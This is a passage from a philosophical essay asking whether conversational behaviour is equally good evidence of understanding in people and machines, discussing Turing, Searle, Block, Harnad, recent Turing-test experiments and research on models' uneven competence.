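To answer like this, the machine needs to know about metre and how people feel in January, and to notice when an examiner is quibbling. A parrot could recite the line but couldn't defend it. Neither could a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet when switched on, which Turing takes to be the sort of thing Jefferson meant by an easy contrivance. Jefferson could hardly object to this distinction. Gonçalves (2024) points out in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* that Jefferson's own lecture had cited Descartes's observation that a parrot repeats only what it has been taught and never uses words to express its own thoughts.

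The philosopher Wolfe Mays, who had taken part in the Manchester seminars, says in *Can Machines Think?* that the examination is irrelevant because Jefferson was asking what caused the sonnet. Thoughts and feelings might have caused it, but so might a bank of electrical switches or monkeys at typewriters.

The monkeys aren't much of a problem for Turing, because even if they typed a sonnet by extraordinary luck, they would need the same luck again for every answer in the examination. The relays are a better example, because an early computer could well be made of them. Mays is right that good answers don't prove that thoughts and feelings produced them. But a bank of neurons produced Jefferson's lecture, and that doesn't show that he had no thoughts while writing it. To use the relays as an argument against the machine, Mays would have to explain why activity in relays can't amount to thinking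 when activity in neurons can.

A large enough set of recordings would be harder to detect than a single one. Block imagined a creature, since nicknamed Blockhead, with a stored response to everything that could happen at each stage of its life. It would pass Turing's examination, yet Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, good answers don't strictly guarantee thought. But nobody could build Blockhead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a table for only 50 exchanges would need about 10 to the power of 22,278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. A real machine that keeps answering well is therefore not just looking up stored replies, although it might be doing something else that falls short of thinking.

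### Whether the critic must choose between solipsism and the game

Turing writes as if Jefferson had to either become a solipsist or accept the imitation game as a test. Mays denies that these are the only options, because people can be directly aware of their own states of mind and still have indirect knowledge of other people's.

Indirect knowledge may rest on more than behaviour. Suppose a woman hears her neighbour cry out after dropping a hammer on his foot. She believes that he is in pain because of the cry, but perhaps also because he has a foot and nerves like hers, and she knows how it feels. If the likeness between their bodies is part of her reason, then an equally convincing cry from a machine gives her less reason to believe that the machine is in pain. She isn't a solipsist, and she is guilty of a double standard only if the likeness turns out not to matter. (Searle's answer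 to this kind of challenge is different again: he says the issue is what people attribute to each other, and not how they know it.)

Turing's argument still has some force against a critic who cites shared biology as a reason to think her neighbour understands. She also relies partly on her neighbour's behaviour, so she can't dismiss everything the machine says as mere behaviour. She has to explain how much the shared biology adds, and why.

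The word "convention" causes a separate difficulty. A convention gives people a reason to act, as Britain's convention of driving on the left does, but it isn't evidence for a belief. If people treated each other as thinkers merely out of politeness, none of them would have learnt that anyone else thinks, and a critic who didn't extend the courtesy to machines would at worst be rude. Few people, though, think they credit their friends with minds only out of politeness.

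Turing could drop the word "convention" and say that people have good grounds for believing that others think, then ask what those grounds are and whether a machine could supply them too. This is a better argument, but a critic could reply that the grounds may include having a human body and brain. The belief is justified only where its grounds are present, so people could not extend it to machines just by agreeing to, as they could with a convention.

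Turing admits that there is a mystery about consciousness, and even "something of a paradox" in any attempt to locate it, but he doubts that anyone needs to solve the mystery before finding out how well machines can play the game. Yet a few pages later he imagines a critic saying that when a machine surprises people, the creative act is theirs and not the machine's. He answers that this leads back to the argument from consciousness, which "we must consider closed". He closes it too quickly, because he has given a good reason not to insist on being the machine before crediting it with thought, but he hasn't shown that a machine without feelings could think.

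### Methods that seem "rather base"

The complaint that a machine only adds up signals is about the machine's workings, not about evidence. Someone can agree that the machine did brilliantly in the examination, then open the cabinet and say that everything inside is arithmetic. Telling this person that other minds are hidden too doesn't answer the complaint, because anyone can inspect the machine's workings.

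Turing comes to this complaint while discussing things people say no machine will ever do, such as be kind, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or be the subject of its own thought. He thinks most of these claims are generalisations from the machines people have seen, which are ugly and each good for only one narrow job. But he adds that the claims are often disguised forms of the argument from consciousness. If somebody says a machine could do one of these things and describes how, people are unimpressed because they think the method, whatever it is, must be mechanical and is therefore "really rather base".

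Turing's discussion of self-directed thought shows how this double standard might arise. He says that when a machine is trying to solve x² − 40x − 11 = 0, it is tempting to describe the equation as the machine's subject matter. In that sense a machine can also be its own subject matter, as when it helps write its own programs or predicts the effect of changes to its own structure. A critic will probably say that this is just more calculation. But the critic asked for something no machine could do, and is now rejecting the method because a machine can carry it out. The critic would reject any other method for the same reason, however good it was.

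Turing had probably met this reaction in person. Chess had for years been his favourite example of machine intelligence. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who helped run the Manchester seminars, held that a machine could play routine chess automatically, as it could practise any art whose rules people can specify. Gonçalves thinks this criticism persuaded Turing to switch from chess to conversation, which has no such set of rules.

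Turing agreed that some methods deserve contempt, including the recorded sonnet. In a talk of about 1951 that Gonçalves quotes, he said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that they automatically gave it a structure someone had intended beforehand. He didn't accept every method that produced the right answers, but he objected to people who reject every method because a machine can follow it.

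Turing's remark about base methods describes how critics react to machines and doesn't mention brains. It becomes a charge of double standards only if the brain's methods would look just as base once someone described them.

### The skin of an onion

Later in the paper, Turing says that when people study the mind or the brain, they find some operations that they can explain in purely mechanical terms. They say that these aren't the real mind, only a skin that they must strip off to reach it. Underneath, they find another operation that they can explain, and they strip that off too. Turing asks whether they will ever reach the "real" mind or will eventually come to a skin with nothing in it. If there is nothing in it, he says, the whole mind is mechanical.

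Suppose a man reads a menu and orders the soup. A scientist explains how the man's eyes detect the edges of the letters, and everyone agrees that detecting edges isn't understanding. The scientist then explains how his brain sorts the edges into letters and the letters into words, and people say that this isn't understanding either. Finally, the scientist explains how the word "soup" brings back memories of soup, which lead him to order it. If every step stops counting as understanding once somebody has explained it, a complete explanation will leave no understanding at all. But the man knew what he was ordering, so it is a mistake to assume that nothing with a mechanical explanation can belong to the mind.

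Turing says that the mind is mechanical if nothing is left after we peel away the operations we can explain mechanically. Someone who makes the double standard objection adds that people would still have minds in that case, so being mechanical can't be enough to disqualify a computer from having one. Turing doesn't spell out this step, but his remark is the closest the paper comes to the reply that neurons also only add up signals.

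Turing didn't think the passage proved much. He called it and the paragraph before it "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than "convincing arguments". His caution is justified, since he only asks what researchers would find if they kept peeling, and in 1950 they had barely started. Someone who regards felt experience as the core of the mind can predict that the peeling will stop there, because an account of how the man recognised and ordered the soup might not explain what it was like for him to taste it. And Searle, who already grants that brains are machines, could accept a complete mechanical account of the human mind. Turing himself remarks that a mechanical mind would not move in jumps between separate states, as a digital computer does, though he thought a computer could imitate such a mind well enough for the game.

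Turing was more confident in a 1951 letter to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves publishes. He didn't expect her to find any clue to essential differences between brains and computers "in neuron behaviour". He argued that if people can describe what neurons do in terms of probabilities, a large and fast enough computer can calculate samples of what a brain made of them would do. He thought the difference was largely a matter of quantity, and that computers might never have enough storage. His argument is about what computers can calculate, so someone could accept all of it and still deny that calculating a brain's behaviour produces understanding.

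Turing also warns against a bad argument on his own side, which attaches importance to the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical. He calls this "a very superficial similarity", because the Analytical Engine, a computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never finished, would have worked entirely by wheels and cards. He recommends looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead. The remark that neurons also add up signals is at least a crude analogy of that kind.

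### What the test was for

Many early readers took Turing to be a behaviourist, someone who holds that thinking consists of behaving in certain ways, or at least that scientists should define it that way. Gonçalves notes that in the 1950s the computer scientist John McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon called Turing's definition of thinking "behavioristic" and counted it an advantage that it avoided notions like consciousness. Mays read Turing similarly but thought this a serious fault, complaining that Turing had changed the meaning of "thinking" so much that it had little in common with the ordinary word. If so, Turing never really answered Jefferson, because the two men were talking about different things.

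Turing's paper doesn't fit this reading very well. He allows that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that the machine would lose the game. He also grants that consciousness is mysterious, which would be strange if he thought behaviour was all there was to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead treats the game as a source of evidence. Good results should make people more confident that a machine is intelligent, especially over many long games against expert interrogators, and bad results later on should make them less confident. On this reading, Blockhead is no objection, because good evidence doesn't have to be conclusive.

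The philosopher Diane Proudfoot gives the observer a larger role. Gonçalves notes that she builds on a 1948 report in which Turing called the idea of intelligence "itself emotional". He wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and that they see little intelligence in behaviour they can explain and predict. Proudfoot takes him to mean that intelligence is like colour or beauty, which people can't define without mentioning how things seem to an observer. On her account, a real computer is intelligent if it seems intelligent to an average interrogator who can ask it about anything. She doesn't say that a computer must pass this test to be intelligent.

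Proudfoot's reading explains why Turing measures how often the interrogator goes wrong. It also fits his remark about base methods, because describing a method changes how people see the machine without changing the machine. But people who don't know the method may not be the right judges. A conjuring trick most impresses people who don't know how it's done, and they aren't the best judges of whether it is magic. Proudfoot could answer that everyone judges their friends without knowing how their brains produce their remarks. A scientist who could predict every word of a conversation might find the speakers less impressive too.

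Gonçalves looks instead at the people Turing was arguing with. He thinks the game was a thought experiment, not a plan for one decisive trial, because Turing keeps changing who plays: a man against a woman, a machine against a woman, a machine against another machine, a machine against a man. Gonçalves compares this to imagining a stone dropped from greater and greater heights, up to the distance of the moon, to see whether at some height it would no longer fall. A critic who accepts one version of the game and rejects the next has to explain which difference between them matters.

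Gonçalves also traces the man and the woman in the game to Jefferson's lecture. Jefferson had said that another tortoise would find a mechanical one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate", and had stressed the effect of sex hormones on behaviour. Gonçalves suggests that Turing replied with a game in which a player without the hormones imitates the behaviour. This is possible, but Turing mentions neither hormones nor tortoises. The evidence that Turing wrote the sonnet examination for Jefferson is much stronger, since he quotes the lecture at length and addresses Jefferson by name.

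Robin Gandy, a friend and former student of Turing's, remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Gandy thought Turing had intended it less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to persuade people to take intelligent machines seriously. The "polite convention" may have been a joke. If so, it's a mistake to criticise it as a theory of how people know about other minds. But Turing's argument still needs such a theory, and the paper doesn't give one.

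## Whether the same behaviour is equally good evidence in people and machines

The other minds reply to the Chinese room is a version of Turing's challenge, which researchers at Yale put to Searle thirty years after Turing's paper. They asked how he knew that other people understood Chinese, or anything else. They argued that he could only go by people's behaviour, and that a computer could in principle pass the same tests. So if he credited other people with understanding, he would have to credit the computer too.

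Searle thinks the objection deserves only a short answer. He says the question is what he attributes to other people when he says that they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argues that understanding can't be just running a program and giving the right answers, because the man in the room does both and understands no Chinese. He adds that anyone who studies minds assumes that minds exist and that people can know about them, as physicists do with physical objects.

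This answer works against anyone who thinks that understanding Chinese is just giving the right answers in Chinese. A doctor diagnoses measles partly by the rash, but measles isn't a rash, and a child who paints on red spots doesn't have it. But the answer depends on the Chinese room, and someone who thinks that the whole room understands Chinese will deny that Searle has found a case of right answers without understanding.

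It also leaves much of Turing's question unanswered, because the doctor still needs a reason to think that a particular child's spots are real. We can assume that minds exist without knowing which things have them, just as physicists can assume that physical objects exist without knowing whether the lake ahead of a traveller is a mirage.

In answering a different objection, Searle considers his critics' example of a robot whose behaviour nobody can tell from a person's. A brain-shaped computer in its head simulates every synapse of a human brain. Searle agrees that people would find it rational, "indeed irresistible", to credit the robot with intentionality as long as they knew nothing more about it. The behaviour would be enough, even if they didn't know about the computer. But he thinks they would change their minds on learning that the robot was following a formal program. So Searle accepts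 that behaviour is evidence of a mind in a machine as well as in a person, but he disagrees with his critics about what should override that evidence.

### Dogs, apes and the argument from analogy

Searle contrasts the robot with dogs and apes. He says people naturally credit these animals with mental states because they can't make sense of the animals' behaviour otherwise, and because they can see that the animals are "made of similar stuff to ourselves", with eyes, noses and skin.

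The appeal to similar stuff belongs to an old account of how people know about other minds, the argument from analogy. A woman called Anna might apply it to her neighbour Ben:

1. Anna knows directly that she understands things.
2. In her own case, understanding goes together with a human brain and with sensible conversation.
3. Ben has a human brain and makes sensible conversation.
4. Therefore Ben probably understands things too.

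A chatbot shares only the conversation, so this argument gives Anna less reason to believe that it understands.

An objector can reply that Anna is assuming what she needs to show. She and Ben may also have the same blood group, but she wouldn't count that as evidence. Having the same kind of brain seems to count only if she already believes that understanding depends on the kind of brain.

The objector is partly right. Suppose Anna has only ever baked one loaf, and it rose, but she doesn't know which ingredient made it rise. If Ben uses the same ingredients in the same way, she can be fairly confident that his loaf will rise too, because it contains whatever made hers rise. If he uses baking powder instead of yeast, she should be less confident, but she has no grounds for predicting that his loaf will stay flat, and in fact it will probably rise. Similarly, the make-up Anna shares with Ben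 gives her a reason to think that he understands, even if she doesn't know which part of it matters. The chatbot's different make-up leaves her unsure whether it understands, and she would need some other reason to conclude that it understands nothing.

The effects of head injuries and anaesthetics show that people stop understanding things when their brains stop working properly. But in these cases nothing takes over the brain's work, so they don't provide the missing evidence about what else could produce understanding.

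Searle assumes more than Anna does, because he speaks of the "same causal stuff" underlying the animals' behaviour and takes for granted that such stuff produces mental states. Eyes and noses are weak evidence of that stuff, since a waxwork has both. He also allows that Martians might have intentionality even though their brains are made of something different, and he says that whether they do is an empirical question. Anyone investigating it would have to start with what the Martians say and do, because there would be no similar stuff to go by.

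### A pen-pal for life

If a shared make-up were essential, people could not know about the mind of someone they had never seen. Harnad, a cognitive scientist who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, describes a version of Turing's test in which the machine is a pen-pal (*Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, 2001). It must be able to correspond with anyone, about anything, for a lifetime, without anyone being able to tell its letters from a person's. The lifetime requirement is meant to rule out tricks that work only for an evening.

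*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier passage in which Harnad argues that someone who had written to a pen-pal all their life would never need to see him to infer that he had a mind. If a machine could do the same, Harnad says, it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a mind "just because it was a machine".

A critic could answer that the letter-writer did rely on her pen-pal's make-up without noticing. Everyone she had ever heard of who wrote letters was human, so she assumed that he was too, and learning that he is a machine removes part of her evidence. A passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* gives a case that avoids this problem. It says that people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien communicating by radio, and that critics who demand a body show a bias "wielded only against AI". The critic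 who quotes the passage thinks this charge is unfair. But nobody would assume that the alien had a human brain, and most people would surely still think somebody was at the other end. Unlike the alien, though, a chatbot learnt to talk from human writing, which suggests another explanation of its letters.

Harnad doesn't conclude that every machine pen-pal would understand. He says there is no better test than whether a machine can do everything that people do, but that passing it doesn't guarantee a mind. He also accepts the core of Searle's argument. If understanding Chinese consisted only of running the right program, then anything that ran the program would understand Chinese, whatever it was made of. But Searle could run it himself and truthfully report that he didn't understand. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope", because it seems to get around the barrier that normally hides one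 mind from another. Turing had said that on the extreme view, the only way to be sure whether a machine thinks is to be the machine, and Searle in effect claims to have been it. Defenders of the systems reply will say that he was only part of the machine, so his failure to understand doesn't show that the whole system failed to.

Harnad's two claims are compatible. Being a machine is no reason to deny that the pen-pal has a mind, but a discovery about how it produces the letters might be.

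### A machine that looks up its answers

The clearest example of such a discovery is Blockhead, Block's machine with a stored reply for everything. Nobody could build it, but Block's argument requires only that it be possible in principle. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a team of programmers who list every hour-long typed conversation between two people in which at least one of them always makes sense. The list is enormous but finite. To keep the machine's answers consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

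When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It does nothing else. It would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for an hour, yet Block says all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it and put it on the list.

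Someone might accuse Block of a double standard, since people don't usually inspect each other's brains before calling a remark intelligent. Block answers with a human example. Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at the same time, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves and playing them against the other, a method he read about in a comic book. Nobody who knows this thinks that his moves show any talent for chess. So with people too, finding out how behaviour was produced can change what it is evidence of.

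Block also doesn't require intelligent beings to work as people do. He would credit his Martians with intelligence, although their minds run on different principles. He only says that producing sensible answers by looking them up isn't intelligent. A critic of machines can therefore consider internal organisation without favouring human brains, as long as the critic would reach the same verdict about a person organised in that way.

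Block considers the objection that he is applying a double standard. If people turned out to process information exactly as his machine does, would he say that they weren't intelligent? He admits that he isn't sure, and that he might have to call the machine intelligent after all. But he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can agree that God would then exist and still be an atheist. Block thinks that common sense and psychology both show that people don't work like his machine.

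His reply is fair. Block objects to how the lookup machine finds its answers, not to its parts, so the remark about neurons adding up signals has no force here, even if the machine's parts are no simpler than neurons. But his argument is hard to apply to anything else. He says that the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and wishes he could say more about what this richness is. Without an account of it, we can use his argument to rule out the lookup machine but not to decide whether a language model is intelligent.

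### What a Turing test measures

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) tested OpenAI's model GPT-4 in Turing's game. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, and took human players for human in 66%. They said they had judged mainly by linguistic style and by social and emotional traits.

In 2025 the same researchers reported an experiment closer to Turing's design, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes how each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at once, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students at the university and the rest recruited through an online platform. A separate replication gave interrogators 15 minutes. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5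 to be the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a particular human character and style. With the same prompt, they judged Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B to be the human 56% of the time, which was not statistically different from how often they chose the people it was compared with.

Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, and they were right about GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time. But the other results make it hard to treat the score as a measure of understanding. Without the character prompt, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 36% of the time, down from 73%. The prompt changed the model's manner but presumably not how much, if anything, it understood, since the model and its knowledge were the same. GPT-4o scored only 21%, slightly below the 23% of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

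ELIZA is a very simple program. Block explains that it mostly looks for certain words and ranks them, so if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Unlike ELIZA, GPT-4o could explain a sonnet or correct a computer program. A test that gives them equal scores can't be measuring what they understand. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models won partly by making the kinds of mistakes a person would make.

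None of this shows that conversation is poor evidence of understanding, because the questions depend on what the questioner wants to find out. An interrogator trying to identify the human player will ask about the weather on campus and watch for a joke. Turing's examiner asked the machine about its sonnet to find out whether it understood what it had written.

### When a machine gets something wrong

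People who doubt that models understand often point to the models' mistakes. *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, gives an example from researchers at Apple. In the problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In 2025 the researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse when an irrelevant remark like this was added to problems.

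Grzankowski and colleagues call this sort of argument the robustness strategy. It starts from the idea that anything with an ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough. If a model fails at one of those tasks, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and confidence that the model has it should fall. They introduce the strategy with the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would suspect that the student had cheated or memorised the answers. The strategy isn't a double standard in itself, because it applies to people too.

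People can apply a double standard to models by treating every slip as proof that the model understands nothing. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that human abilities also fail in predictable ways. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. In another experiment, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and later confidently misremember "sleep" as being on it. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a person is able to do, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion, so they don't conclude from these mistakes that people can't read or that they know nothing about the Bible.

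Models make some similar mistakes. An old riddle describes a boy whose father dies in a car crash and whose surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave this answer to a version in which the mother dies instead. This looks a lot like the mistake about Moses, since a familiar question triggers a familiar answer. Other failures are more like bad eyesight. Models were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters.

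These comparisons give critics a reason to be careful, but they don't excuse every mistake. Most people who hear the question about Moses again, slowly, will notice what is wrong with it. There would be a stronger case against a model that kept failing however carefully someone explained the problem. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability. They think the hard cases are models that do at least as well as people on some tasks but make mistakes unlike human ones on others. Judging those cases requires deciding which features of human performance are part of understanding itself and which are merely how people happen to do it.

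### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that mistakes unlike those people make change what a test score means. An examiner can ask only a few questions about any concept, and so needs a reason to think that whoever answers them correctly would get the rest right too. When the test-taker is a person, the examiner has such a reason, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

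Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. But a machine might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, and so answer every keystone question correctly yet still make mistakes about the concept elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of that name. Tests made for people are therefore certain to be valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

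If full marks on an exam are better evidence of understanding in a person than in a model, an examiner can award both full marks and reasonably conclude that only the person understands the subject. This isn't a double standard, because the examiner requires the same thing of both, the ability to use the concept correctly in general. Similarly, a bathroom scale that is accurate on a hard floor may be wrong on a carpet, and it is fair to trust it only on the floor if someone has checked how it performs on the carpet. The examiner likewise needs evidence that the marks are a less reliable sign of understanding in models.

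Mancoridis and colleagues tried to check. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example of their own, and edit one. The potemkin rate measures how often a model failed at these tasks after giving a correct definition:

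| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The classification figures look worse than they are because the researchers doubled the error rate. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so doubling makes a score of 1 mean pure guesswork. The overall rate of 0.55 means that the models got between a quarter and a third of the questions wrong, which is still a lot for models that had just given the correct definition.

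Giving a definition might be too easy a test of understanding, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without ever having used it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where a model had correctly defined a concept and correctly classified several examples of it. The model's later answers were only modestly more reliable in those cases.

They also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to say whether it was one. On a scale from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for guesswork, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude-3.5 scored 0.61. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are incoherent as well as mistaken. That conclusion fits these two models much better than DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.04, or OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 0.03. In another test, nine models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered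 correctly, answered them, and marked their own answers. The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, which the researchers consider a lower bound because models may also miss their own mistakes.

The argument's weak point is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with selected examples, not with people's scores on the same tests. Plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one in correct iambic pentameter. The formal definition is also strict, because it treats an understanding of a concept as a complete list of verdicts on possible examples, and one wrong verdict makes the understanding faulty. It doesn't allow for slips, so a poet who once miscounted the syllables in a haiku wouldn't count as understanding haiku.

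In the opening example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. But if a person wrote a bad line and saw at once what was wrong with it, most teachers would take that as a sign that the person understood rhyme and had been careless. Showing that models are different would require many such cases and a human comparison group.

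### Testing machines like babies and animals

Mitchell also argues in The Yale Review that tests made for people can mislead when models take them. The people who set an exam for lawyers assume, for example, that candidates haven't memorised large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen many of the earlier problems. To that extent its answers were like those of Block's machine, and a student who had seen the exam paper beforehand would deserve the same suspicion.

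Mitchell proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence", thinks researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it, and sees a warning in Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do mathematics in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers to sums with his hoof, but he was responding to small movements that his questioners made without realising it, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. His taps were the same as those of a horse that could add, so it took a controlled experiment to tell the difference. The Yale Review describes a similar case, in which a neural network was more likely to call a skin growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant growths beside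 one.

Mitchell is confident that whatever internal models of the world language models may have, they "are not like ours". This is a weaker claim than saying that language models understand nothing, since Block's Martians could understand things even though their minds work differently from ours. Her proposal also treats machines much as scientists already treat other unfamiliar minds. For example, psychologists check whether a baby is looking at the toy or at its mother, and nobody considers this prejudice against babies.

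The best evidence of ability has improved a great deal since the Potemkin study. In December 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a five-page paper by one of its models that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The model proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. According to the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, programs that check every step of a proof accepted a formal version. This success avoids the trouble with Turing tests because a charming manner can't affect a proof checker's result. The model also can't have looked the proof up, as Block's machine would have to, because nobody had found it before. And the proof required the model to use its definitions correctly as well as state them, which the models in the Potemkin study often failed to do.

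If a human mathematician produced a new proof of this kind, nobody would doubt that the mathematician understood the problem. A critic who doubts it in the model's case can't reasonably dismiss the proof because a machine wrote it, and can't cite mistakes by GPT-4o as though they were the model's own. The critic could ask for the sort of check that exposed Clever Hans, for instance by changing the problem slightly and seeing whether the model notices which steps no longer work. (The critic might also mean that the model feels nothing, which a proof can't settle.)

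When a model produces such a proof, people can't infer that it has the rest of a mathematician's abilities. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI abilities remain uneven because some brain functions shape people's behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so models get little chance to learn them. Their examples include keeping track of one's own thinking, adapting flexibly, and continuing to learn over a lifetime. They present evidence that current benchmarks largely fail to measure these functions. A person who can settle a famous problem can almost certainly tell when an easier one is beyond them. Researchers have to test separately whether a model can do this, and a model that failed the test might still have understood the proof.

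## Searle's distinction between running a program and having the brain's causal powers

In reply to the remark that neurons only pass on signals too, Searle agrees that they pass on signals, but he thinks their biology also produces thoughts and feelings, which a program can't do just by running. This is the best-known attempt to name a relevant difference between brains and machines. He stated it most formally in a January 1990 Scientific American article, which appeared beside the Churchlands' criticism of him.

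### Searle's axioms

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, begins with three axioms:

1. "Computer programs are formal (syntactic)." A program's rules pick out symbols by their shapes, and users can take the symbols to stand for whatever they like.
2. "Human minds have mental contents (semantics)." When Searle thinks about the last presidential election, words go through his mind, and they are about the election because he knows what they mean.
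3. "Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics." Handling symbols correctly by shape isn't the same as knowing what they mean, and doesn't guarantee it. He takes the Chinese room to have shown this.

He concludes that programs are "neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds". A fourth axiom, "Brains cause minds", gives him three more conclusions:

- Anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's.
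- An artificial brain would have to duplicate those powers, which it couldn't do just by running a program.
- Human brains don't produce minds solely by running a program either.

Searle holds that brains are machines that think. He also says that a brain can count as a computer, because people can describe it as running programs, and in that sense some computers think. He allows that someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He denies only that anything thinks or understands solely because it runs a program. He opposes the view he calls strong AI, which holds that anything running the right program must have a mind, even if it is made of beer cans, wires and windmills.

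Someone who cites Searle to show that a chatbot can't understand goes beyond his axioms, because the chatbot's program runs on chips, which have physical powers of their own. Searle did think that the computers of his day understood nothing, but he needed the further premise that their hardware lacked whatever causal powers let brains understand.

### Water pipes in place of neurons

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT stated the double standard objection outright in what Searle calls the brain simulator reply to the Chinese room. They described a program that copies the neuron firings at each synapse (a junction where one neuron affects another) in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. The program takes in the same Chinese sentences and gives the same answers. If the machine running it doesn't understand the story, they asked, wouldn't we have to deny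 that the speaker does?

Searle remarks that simulating the brain is an odd proposal for supporters of strong AI, since they had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then imagines a man operating an elaborate system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in an English rule book which taps to turn. Once he has turned them, the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who thinks that the man and the pipes together do, he replies that the man could in principle imagine the pipes and do all the work in his head, still without understanding Chinese.

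Searle concludes that the simulation copies the wrong thing about the brain. It reproduces the pattern of the firings, which he calls a "formal shadow", but not what they physically cause. He gave a similar example about feeling in an exchange with the biologist John Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books. Cocaine changes how the brain takes up the chemical norepinephrine. Someone could model this as accurately as they liked by arranging beer cans to represent the synapses and bombarding them with ping-pong balls to represent the norepinephrine. Searle says no neurobiologist seriously believes that the beer cans would feel high.

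So Searle can say why the Chinese speaker understands and the machine doesn't. She understands because of what her neurons cause, and the machine shares only their pattern. If he is right about this, he isn't guilty of a double standard.

Searle's water pipes are weak evidence for his view. As in the Chinese room, the man's ignorance doesn't show what the whole system understands. The system would also be far bigger than the plumbing of a house. If it had one tap for each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections, a man turning one every second without sleeping would need about three million years to turn them all once.

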